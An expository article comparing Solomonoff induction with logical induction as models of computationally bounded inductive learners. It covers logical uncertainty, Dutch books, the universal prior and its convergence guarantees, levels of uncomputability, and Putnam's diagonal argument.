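# Bounded rationality in inductive learners: logical induction and Solomonoff induction compared

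## What does it mean for a learner to be computationally bounded?

An inductive learner uses past observations to predict what comes next. In the mathematical version, it reads data one item at a time and, before each item, assigns a probability to every value the item could take. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in 1964. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter programs, and no computer can run it exactly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner called a logical inductor, which a computer can run, though very slowly. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Comparing the two means asking how much computation a learner may use, and what guarantees about its predictions are still possible when that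 amount is finite.

A learner is computationally bounded when it has to state its probabilities before it can work out everything that its information implies. This happens even with trivial questions. Most people know that a sum of ones is even exactly when the number of ones is even, but they still have to count when they are shown a long row of ones joined by plus signs and asked whether the total is even. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore picture a reasoner who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day, with a row for every sentence. The reasoner's beliefs on a given day are the numbers in that day's column, and they don't include anything the reasoner could have inferred with another hour of work.

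### Loss and regret

Learners are usually compared by their logarithmic loss. A learner that gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. A forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit. A forecast of 0.9 loses about 0.15 bits if the event happens and about 3.3 bits if it doesn't, and a learner that gave probability 0 to what happened loses an infinite amount. If an event has chance $q$, forecasting $q$ gives the lowest expected loss, so a learner gains nothing by misreporting its probabilities. The product of the learner's successive probabilities is the probability it assigned to the whole sequence, so its total loss is $-\log_2$ of that probability.

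Total loss alone is a poor guide to quality, because some data are hard for everyone: a thousand tosses of a fair coin cost a sensible forecaster a thousand bits. Regret corrects for this. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen rival on the same data:

$$R_n = L_n(\text{learner}) - L_n(\text{rival}).$$

On a 100-bit sequence that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, a learner that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit has a total log loss of 100 bits. A rival that assigns probability 0.99 to alternation from the start has a loss of about 1.45 bits, so the learner's regret is about 98.5 bits. Regret is negative when the learner beats the rival. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss is no worse than the rival's in the limit, which is what doing "nearly as well" usually means.

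Mathematical sentences fit the same scheme with one complication, which is that the score may arrive very late, since someone first has to settle the sentence. (Logical induction keeps score by gains and losses on bets, not by logarithmic loss.)

### Degrees of computability

"Bounded" can mean several things, and a few terms from the theory of computation keep them apart.

A quantity is *computable* if some program always halts with the answer. The digits of π are computable because a known program can print the digit at any given position. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether an arbitrary program ever halts is not computable. It is still *limit-computable*, meaning that some program produces successive guesses that converge to the right value, though one may never know when they are close. The method is to run the program, guess "runs forever" while it keeps going, and switch to "halts"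 if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but even after ten billion steps, an observer can't tell just from watching whether it will still change.

One way to guess whether a program halts is to run it, guessing 0 for "runs forever" until it stops and 1 for "halts" from then on. These guesses can only rise, so the quantity they approach is *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. If the labels are swapped, the guesses can only fall. The quantity is still limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below, because running such a program alongside the original one would decide whether any given program halts. Solomonoff's universal prior, the weighted mixture of all programs, is lower semicomputable but not computable.

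All of these terms ignore time. To limit time, Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence *efficiently computable* if a program can produce its $n$-th item, on day $n$, in a number of steps at most polynomial in $n$. Consider the sentence "the $2^n$-th binary digit of π is 1". Writing it down on day 50 is quick, because the position takes only 51 binary digits to write. Finding out whether it is true takes roughly $2^{50}$ steps or more by known methods, which is over a quadrillion. So the sequence of sentences is efficiently computable, but as far as anyone knows, the sequence of answers is not. The polynomial limit is partly a convenience, since a program that takes $n^{100}$ steps meets it but is useless in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as $n^2$ steps, would give "dumber" learners that run faster.

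### The far digit of π

Suppose a computer is about to print a number and you don't know which. You might not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss you didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, which you can remove only by looking, not by thinking more. Or you might know the program and its input, and know that it prints the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, but not have worked out what that digit is. This is logical uncertainty, which more thinking could remove without any new observation.

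Ordinary probability theory handles the coin well and has no room for the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues give a short argument for this. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so it follows from any premise you like, including 1+1=2. Now, whenever A implies B, the probability axioms give $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$, because B holds in every case in which A holds and perhaps in others too. Hence

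$$\Pr(\varphi) \ge \Pr(1+1=2) = 1.$$

If φ is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1, so φ has probability 0. Nearly anyone asked about the digit would say 10%, but a coherent reasoner (one whose probabilities obey the axioms) can only answer 0 or 1.

This assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows without having to compute them. Resolving to follow the axioms carefully doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because following them itself takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of equivalent statements, which must get equal probabilities even though discovering that they are equivalent can take a great deal of work.

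The difficulty carries over to choices. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer an agent two options. One pays the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, the only advice is to compute the digit and then choose, which nobody can do. If the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss to anyone with realistic resources, the sensible choice is surely the 0.6, and we would like a theory under which that choice is rational.

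Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as a description of the ideal reasoner and accept that everyone else falls short to some degree. They may be right about ideals, but this doesn't much help the person choosing between the two options. Someone who says 10% about the decimal digit and someone who says 90% both fall short of the ideal, and the axioms give no reason to prefer the first.

### Dutch books

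The best-known argument for the axioms of probability is about betting. It treats a person's probability for a claim as the price at which they would happily buy or sell a ticket that pays \$1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain will pay \$1.20 for the pair of tickets. Exactly one of them will pay out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair according to the person's own probabilities but together guaranteeing a loss. A Dutch book can be made against someone exactly when their prices break the axioms, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea around 1930 to defend probability theory.

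The standard is far too strict for a limited reasoner. If someone prices the ticket on φ at 10 cents, a bookie who has looked up the digit can profit from a single bet. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is a 3, the bookie sells the ticket for 10 cents and pays out nothing. In general, a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, an observation Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990).

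The bet on φ loses in every logically possible case, because π could not consistently have had a different digit. By de Finetti's standard, accepting such a bet is irrational. Losing a coin bet to a bookie who had peeked at the coin is only bad luck, because the coin could have landed the other way and the reasoner would then have won. Whether a loss shows irrationality therefore depends on which cases one counts as possible.

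### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good (1950) had already recognized the difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He wrote that it is natural, for betting purposes, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but his own theory, like most others, ruled that out. One of his axioms required equivalent propositions to have equal probabilities, and he proposed applying it only if "you have seen that" they are equivalent. Beliefs later found to contain a contradiction are then "now unreasonable", whereas under the original theory they were unreasonable from the start. Good thought the change had practical value because chess players and applied mathematicians constantly act on claims they only find very likely. For instance, people assume that a convergent sequence is near its limit because its last three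 terms are close together.

L. J. Savage, one of the main developers of the modern theory of subjective probability, discussed the same example in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He pointed out that a person made to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted the theory extended to account for the cost of thinking.

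In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper), Ian Hacking starts from Savage's question and proposes replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A claim stays possible for you until you know it is false. The rule that $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ applies to you only once you know that A implies B. In this sense of knowledge, you can know one claim, know that it implies another, and still not know the other because you never put the two together. On this account, a price of 10 cents for φ is acceptable until you compute the digit, because until then, as far as you know, the bookie could lose.

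This removes the absurd demand but puts few constraints in its place. Before the proof arrives, a reasoner can give 90% to the digit being a 9, for no reason, without breaking Hacking's rules or Good's. Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's approach close in spirit to theirs, but they also object that relaxing the axioms until someone proves the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

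A track record can supply some of what is missing. Suppose the same reasoner bets on many far digits, each time putting 90% on a 9 and splitting the rest evenly. If the ten digits turn up equally often, its average log loss is about 5.9 bits per digit, against 3.3 for a rival that gives each digit 10%. Its regret grows without limit, by about 2.5 bits per digit, and a learner that tracks its losses can notice this. However, this standard does not evaluate any single prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues say so explicitly about their own theory, which requires a rational agent to converge to even odds on remote binary digits but not to start there. They also hold that no theory could prescribe the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

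### Where the bound can fall

Savage's remark about cost suggests one way to model a limited reasoner: penalise computation. Good later called the resulting ideal "type II" rationality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes as maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. The alternative is to cap computation, so that it carries no penalty up to a limit and is unavailable beyond it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces both approaches through game theory, where Ariel Rubinstein penalised players for complexity and Abraham Neyman restricted them to machines with a limited number of internal states. The theory of inductive learners mostly uses caps. A cap can apply to the learner, to the rivals in the regret formula, or to the process that generates the data, and these are easy to confuse.

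Suppose the bit on day $n$ is the $2^n$-th binary digit of π. A learner with no time limit computes each bit and loses nothing. If no polynomial-time method predicts these bits better than guessing, a learner limited to polynomial time can do no better in the long run than to assign each bit probability 1/2, which loses 1 bit a day. That condition is an assumption, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no result on whether one can beat chance on the $n$-th digit in fewer than about $n$ steps.

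Whether these forecasts are good depends on the rivals they are compared with. A rival with $4^n$ steps on day $n$ has ample time to compute the digit, so the learner's regret against it after $n$ days is $n$ bits, as bad as never learning anything. Against rivals that must also run in polynomial time, the same forecasts have a regret per day that goes to zero. One of these rivals might have memorised the first thousand bits and gain a thousand bits on the learner, but after that it has to guess too.

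Changing the data has an equally large effect. If the bit on day $n$ is the $n$-th binary digit instead of the $2^n$-th, a polynomial-time learner has time to compute every bit, and the gap between it and the unlimited learner disappears.

Solomonoff induction puts no limit on the learner's computation. Its rivals include every computable predictor, however slow, and its best-known guarantee assumes that the data come from a computable source. A logical inductor's rivals are traders, which are efficiently computable strategies for betting against its probabilities. The sentences it must assign probabilities to can be about computations far beyond any polynomial limit. In principle, other sets of rivals can be used. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any set, and mention all three-layer neural networks and all 8-megabyte programs as examples. The logical inductor itself only has to be computable,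 so it may take far longer to compute each day's probabilities than any trader takes to choose its bets. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical.

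## How does Solomonoff induction predict, and what does it guarantee?

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit from the programs whose output agrees with the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Solomonoff's 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, sets out four models of induction and gives heuristic arguments that three of them are equivalent. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

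### The universal prior

The definition needs a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program if its input includes a description of that program. This computer reads its input one bit at a time, prints output bits as it goes, and can't erase what it has printed. Suppose that the input comes from tossing a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

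$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the computer $U$, given the program $p$, prints something that begins with $x$.

The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer produce $x$ without their last bit. If it also included the same programs with useless bits added at the end, the total would be infinite. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ useless bits, and adding one of them multiplies a program's weight by $2^{-n}$, so every value of $n$ would add the program's full weight again. No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another (the set is "prefix-free"), so a sequence of coin tosses can start with at most one of them, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

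To predict, the learner asks how much of the weight behind $x$ is also behind $x$ followed by the bit $b$:

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

A toy machine with four kinds of input shows how this works. It isn't universal, but the sums are easy to do by hand.

| Input begins with | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0s forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0101… forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/8 |
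| 111 | a single 0, then nothing more | 1/8 |

The output begins with 0 if the tosses begin with 0, 10, 111 or 1100 (in the last case, the machine copies the final 0). So $M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16$. Similarly, $M(00) = 17/32$ and $M(01) = 9/32$. After a single 0, the learner gives probability 17/30, or about 0.57, to another 0, and 0.3 to a 1. After 0101, only the alternating program and the copying program are left, and the copying program outputs 0101 only if the four tosses it copies are 0101. The learner therefore gives probability about 0.985 to another 0.

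### Missing probability

The two predictions after a single 0 add up to about 0.87. The missing 0.13 comes from the input 111, which makes the machine print one 0 and then nothing more. $M$ is therefore a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than one. This program is easy to find and remove on the toy machine, but on a universal computer no general method can determine which programs have printed their last bit, for much the same reason that none can determine which programs halt.

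Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the two predictions so that they add up to 1:

$$M'(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

In the toy example, normalising turns 0.57 and 0.3 into about 0.65 and 0.35. Solomonoff argues for normalising in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) because the errors can then shrink much faster. But while $M$ is lower semicomputable, Sterkenburg points out that the normalised version is only limit-computable.

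### Dominance

The programs used to define $M$ are deterministic, but $M$ can still learn that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. This works because a program can use the rest of its input as a source of randomness, as the toy machine's copying program does.

Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let $K(\mu)$ be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. As before, no program is the beginning of another. $K(\mu)$ is very small for a fair coin and about a thousand bits for a coin whose bias has a thousand patternless binary digits.

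A computer that can calculate $\mu$ can turn coin tosses into a sample from it. It reads the tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. It divides that range into a part of length $\mu(0)$ and a part of length $\mu(1)$, and prints 0 or 1 as soon as the digits determine which part contains the number. It then divides that part in the same way for the next bit, and so on.

Suppose the instructions for this procedure take $a$ bits, in addition to the $K(\mu)$ bits for $\mu$ itself. Random tosses begin with exactly this code with probability $2^{-K(\mu)-a}$. When they do, the output begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. There may be many other ways to get $x$, but they can only add to the total, so

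$$M(x) \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x), \qquad c = 2^{-a}.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every string and every $\mu$. This property, called dominance, means that $M$ gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it.

Levin's version of the theory reaches the same result from a different definition. It mixes hypotheses that may themselves be random:

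$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that approximates $\nu$ from below. (A program can list all of these, but no program can list exactly the computable distributions.) Here dominance takes one line, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. $M$ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the terms in $\xi$, and $\xi$ dominates it. In the other direction, $\xi$ is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and a version of the coin-toss argument that Levin worked out for all of these shows that $M$ dominates $\xi$.

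Dominance already limits regret. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides shows that $M$'s total log loss exceeds $\mu$'s by at most $K(\mu) + a$ bits, on every sequence and at every length, even if the data have nothing to do with $\mu$. A predictor with a 100-bit program can therefore beat $M$ by at most $100 + a$ bits in total, however long the sequence. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates this by noting that the mixture contains an exact copy of you predicting the same bits, with a very low starting weight because you are so complex. If a person's predictions are computable, that person can beat $M$ by at most the length of their own description plus a constant.

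### The convergence theorem

Low total loss doesn't show directly that each prediction comes close to the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions do converge, provided that the data come from a computable distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + C.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before bit $t$, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over data drawn from $\mu$, and $C$ doesn't depend on $\mu$. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the bound in this form. Other texts state it with $\ln 2$ in place of $(\ln 2)/2$ because they add the errors on both possible bits.

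The proof measures each forecast by its relative entropy, the expected extra log loss from using a wrong probability. If the true chance of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, this is

$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

(With natural logarithms, one bit of loss counts as $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.) By dominance, every string satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le (K(\mu)+a)\ln 2.$$

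Both $\mu(x)$ and $M(x)$ are products of successive predictions, apart from a factor of at most 1 in $M(x)$ that can only tighten the bound below. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is therefore a sum with one term per bit, and on average each term is the relative entropy of the forecast for that bit. So the expected total of the relative entropies is at most $(K(\mu)+a)\ln 2$, however many bits there are.

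The last step, from relative entropy to squared error, uses Pinsker's inequality, $2(p-q)^2 \le d(p,q)$. For example, if the true chance is $p = 0.9$ and the forecast is $q = 0.7$, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is about 0.116. Halving the bound on total relative entropy then gives the theorem, with $C = (a \ln 2)/2$. The inequality still holds if $M$ assigns a 0 less than $1-q$, because the missing probability only makes the relative entropy larger. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends the argument to data from any finite alphabet.

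### A source of 100 bits

If $K(\mu) = 100$ and we ignore the constant for now, the expected total squared error is at most $100 \times 0.3466$, or about 34.7. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so in expectation at most about 3,470 predictions are off by that much, even if the data never end. For errors above 0.5, the expected number is at most about 139.

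These are averages, so an unlucky run could have more errors. But Hutter notes that a bound of this kind also limits the chance of a bad run. In the example, the chance that more than about 347,000 predictions are off by more than 0.1 is below 1%.

A stronger guarantee holds for deterministic sources, such as a program that prints the digits of π. Such a source gives the actual data probability 1, so it has no log loss, and $M$'s total log loss is at most 100 bits. $M$ loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, so this always happens fewer than 100 times, not just on average.

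The theorem doesn't determine when the large errors will end. Solomonoff describes a system that has answered many questions about algebra with small errors and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. The system will do badly for a while, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, and so a larger $K(\mu)$.

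In some cases, the data seen so far allow a tighter bound on future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of a source that repeats the same complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The original bound is of the order of a million. After one complete copy, the bound depends on the length of the shortest program for the source given the image. That program only has to repeat the image, so the bound on future errors becomes very small.

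Individual predictions can still be odd. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ gives the next bit being 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "print a million ones and then a zero" is a shorter program. Rathmanner and Hutter think it makes some sense to be more cautious when $n$ is simple. The effect is limited because these probabilities have a finite sum over all $n$.

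The theorem implies that $M$'s predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Convergence can still fail on some sequences, even when the source is computable. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* constructs a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for $\mu$, and a universal prior whose predictions fail to converge on it. Such sequences have total probability zero under $\mu$, so they don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on every random sequence.

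### The choice of machine

The figure of 100 bits depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Different computers give different values of $K(\mu)$ and different versions of $M$. Any universal computer can simulate any other if its input starts with a suitable piece of code, so changing computers changes $K(\mu)$ by at most the length of that code, which is the same for every $\mu$.

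That code can be arbitrarily long. If it takes 1,000 bits, a source of 100 bits on one computer may need 1,100 on another. The bound on total squared error then rises from 34.7 to about 381, and the bound on the number of errors above 0.1 rises from 3,470 to about 38,100. This larger bound on the number of errors doesn't limit the first 38,100 predictions at all, since a learner can't make more errors than predictions. Someone could also design a computer on which a favourite hypothesis takes a single bit.

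Solomonoff regarded the freedom to choose the computer as useful. A researcher can build in prior knowledge by giving short codes to concepts that are likely to help, which lowers $K(\mu)$ and the expected error. This is reasonable, but it means that the guarantee for any realistic amount of data depends on how well the researcher chose those codes.

The effect of the choice doesn't necessarily fade as data accumulate, either. If the source is computable, all versions of $M$ converge to the same probabilities with probability 1. But Sterkenburg points out that for any two versions there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

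### Does it solve the problem of induction?

David Hume's problem of induction is to say what justifies conclusions about things we haven't observed. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves deductive reasoning. They argue that ordinary Bayesian statistics explains how to update beliefs, but not which hypotheses to consider or how much weight to give each at the start. $M$ specifies both. It includes every computable process, which they think leaves out almost nothing, since every physical system we know of is computable. It gives every hypothesis a nonzero weight, with more weight on simpler ones.

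$M$ also avoids a problem with older methods. Laplace's method, applied to ravens, spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ones. A proportion of exactly 100% then has probability zero, and seeing more black ravens can never raise it. Under $M$, "all ravens are black" starts with positive weight because it has a short program, and its probability tends to 1 if the source is computable and never produces a raven of another colour.

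Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but rejects the conclusion. He uses a distinction from *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) between universal reliability and universal optimality. A universally reliable method predicts well whatever process generates the data, while a universally optimal one predicts about as well as any other method whatever the data are.

The convergence theorem guarantees reliable prediction only if the source is computable. This is an assumption about the world, including the parts we haven't observed, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate. The need for this assumption seems to be a decisive objection to using the theorem to answer Hume, who asked what could justify any such assumption. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that $M$ assumes far less than the usual statistical methods, most of which start from a much narrower set of hypotheses.

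Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes much to the convergence guarantee. The proof uses only dominance, which a mixture has as long as every hypothesis has positive weight. If $\mu$ has weight $w$, then $\log_2(1/w)$ replaces $K(\mu)$ in the bound. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) proved that the fair coin in the definition of $M$ can be replaced by any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Feeding universal computers from such a source gives exactly the same class of priors. With a different source, a program's probability need not depend on its length.

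Defenders can answer that weights based on program length are still the safest choice. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any other reasonable weights give about the same bounds or weaker ones, because a computable list of weights can itself serve as a code for the hypotheses. $K(\mu)$ therefore exceeds $\log_2(1/w)$ by at most the length of a program for the list, plus a constant. The argument is good when there is plenty of data and the list has a short program. But program lengths still depend on the computer, so the argument can't show that one person's idea of simplicity is better than another's for a particular set of data.

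Optimality looks more promising, because the regret bound holds for any data and so needs no assumption about nature. The bound does require a limit on which rival methods count, and computability is a natural limit, since any method that people could follow is presumably computable. But $M$'s own predictions aren't computable, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method could take its place. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that no prediction method is universal in the intended sense. $M$ does nearly as well as every method that people could use, but it isn't one of those methods. If a universal predictor doesn't have to be computable, he sees little reason to prefer $M$ to a plain mixture of all computable distributions, which also converges on every computable source and whose probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling.

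## Where does Solomonoff induction assume unlimited computation?

Solomonoff induction in effect assumes logical omniscience about programs, because to calculate $M$ exactly, a learner would have to know what every program prints, however long it takes. A program's weight depends on its length, not its running time. Suppose again that the bit on day $n$ is the $2^n$-th binary digit of π, and that a 200-bit program prints these digits. Ignoring the constant, the bound for deterministic sources implies that $M$ assigns the correct digit a probability of at least 1/2 on more than 800 of the first 1,000 days. Some of those digits would take over $2^{800}$ steps to compute by known methods.

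### Programs that stop printing

A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and adds $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total whenever a program of $\ell$ bits finishes printing $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but the computer needs an upper bound to know how close it is. The upper bound depends on the undecided sequences of coin tosses, those whose output so far agrees with $x$ but is too short. $M(x)$ could exceed the running total by as much as their total probability.

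The computer could approximate the probability despite the infinite number of programs if the machine printed forever on all sequences of tosses except a set of probability zero. The undecided probability would then shrink to zero, and the computer could stop once it fell below any chosen tolerance. Sterkenburg notes that such machines produce exactly the computable distributions.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more. On the toy machine from the previous section, the input 111 produces a single 0 and then nothing. Someone who can only watch that machine run will find a weight of 17/32 for the string 00, with another 1/8 undecided however long they wait. They can conclude only that $M(00)$ is between 17/32 and 21/32. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the same reason for the uncomputability.

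### Predictions are ratios

A prediction needs two of these sums, because $M(1 \mid x) = M(x1)/M(x)$. Both approximations can only rise, but their ratio can move in either direction. Suppose a computer has found programs with a total weight of 0.010 that print $x$, and those that go on to print a 1 have a weight of 0.008. It currently gives a 1 a probability of 0.8. If slower programs with a weight of 0.030 then turn out to print $x$ followed by a 0, the prediction falls to 0.008/0.040, or 0.2, though later discoveries could raise it again.

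To confirm that the true prediction is above 0.7, the computer has to find enough weight behind $x1$, which takes a finite time. It also has to show that the weight behind $x$ will never grow too large, and no finite run can check every later stage. The approximation converges, but nobody can usefully bound its error at a given time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare it to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it.

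The error bounds from the previous section also depend on an uncomputable quantity, $K(\mu)$. The length of any program for the source is an upper limit on $K(\mu)$, but no general method can rule out a shorter program.

### How uncomputable is it?

Leike and Hutter worked out exactly how uncomputable several versions of the universal prior are. They studied $M$, its normalised form $M'$, and $\overline{M}$, which leaves out every program that prints only finitely many bits. Some of their results refer to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

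| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below or from above |
| $M'$ (normalised) | Limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below or from above | The same |
| $\overline{M}$ (endless output only) | Not limit-computable; a program with a halting oracle can approximate it from above | Limit-computable only with a halting oracle |

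The negative results for $\overline{M}$ hold for specially built universal computers, while those for $M$ and $M'$ hold for all of them.

$\overline{M}$ is the hardest to compute because it excludes programs that don't print forever, and deciding whether a program prints forever is harder than deciding whether it halts. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. But while a program is still running, no finite amount of observation can confirm that it will print forever or that it has stopped printing for good.

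Leike and Hutter's proof uses a program $p_n$ for each number $n$. The program prints a label, made of $n+1$ ones and a zero, and then works through an endless list of searches, printing another 0 whenever it completes one. It prints forever only if every search succeeds. They chose the searches so that no program could produce guesses that converge to the right answer about whether every search succeeds, for every $n$. They designed a universal computer on which all the other programs give equal weight to the label and its mirror image, with 0s and 1s swapped. On this computer, the probability $\overline{M}$ gives the label is $2^{-n-2}$ higher than the probability it gives the mirror image if $p_n$ prints forever, and the two are equal if it doesn't. Guesses that converge to $\overline{M}$ would therefore give guesses that converge to the right answer about whether $p_n$ prints forever,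 which is impossible.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal model should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can even approach it. Only $M$, not $\overline{M}$, meets this standard. In a sense, being able to approximate $M$ at all requires letting it lose some probability to programs that stop printing.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no computable learner can have the same guarantee. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reports that Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine". Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, and Putnam proved that no machine can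 meet both requirements.

Given any computable predictor $P$, we can build a sequence against it one bit at a time. At each step, we run $P$ on the bits so far and append the bit to which $P$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 if they are tied.

The sequence is computable because $P$ always halts, so a program that contains $P$'s code can produce every bit. $P$ gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the correct bits and its log loss grows by at least one bit every round. A predictor that runs this program gives each correct bit probability 1 and has zero log loss. After $n$ rounds, $P$'s regret against this predictor is at least $n$ bits.

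The sequence can be simple. After $k$ ones in $n$ bits, Laplace's method assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1. At the start this is 1/2, a tie, so the construction writes 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the construction writes 1. The next prediction is a tie again, and the one after that gives 2/5 to a 1. The construction therefore writes 0101… forever, and Laplace's method never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, even though the pattern is obvious.

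The argument needs a small change if $P$'s probabilities are real numbers that a program can only approximate, though to any chosen accuracy, because no program can then always recognise an exact tie. A program can instead calculate the probabilities to within 0.01 and write whichever bit seems no more likely than the other. That bit's true probability is at most 0.51, so $P$ still loses at least 0.97 bits per round.

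The sequence depends on the predictor, and a rival predictor can succeed on it. Adding that rival to $P$'s hypotheses gives a better predictor, but if the new predictor is computable, it also fails on some sequence.

The same construction shows why $M$ can't be computable. If it were, the construction would produce a computable sequence whose first $n$ bits have probability at most $2^{-n}$ under $M$. But by dominance, for any computable sequence, $M$ gives the first $n$ bits at least some fixed positive probability, however large $n$ is. If that probability is $2^{-100}$, the two bounds contradict each other at bit 101. The plain mixture of all computable distributions also dominates them, so it isn't computable either.

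### Does approximation avoid the argument?

Putnam's argument does not apply in one respect to Levin's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, because the class contains $M$, which dominates the whole class. Building a sequence against a predictor requires finding out at each step which bit the predictor rates lower, but an approximation from below can only confirm that a probability is above some value, not that it is low.

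Sterkenburg gives a short proof that this escape doesn't extend to predictions. Suppose a program could approximate $M$'s predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that $M$ gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, writing a 0 instead, and repeating the process forever. Each confirmation must eventually come, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, and $M$ converges on every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is also computable, but it contains infinitely many 0s, each of which $M$ gave a probability below 1/2. This contradicts $M$'s convergence, so the program can't exist.

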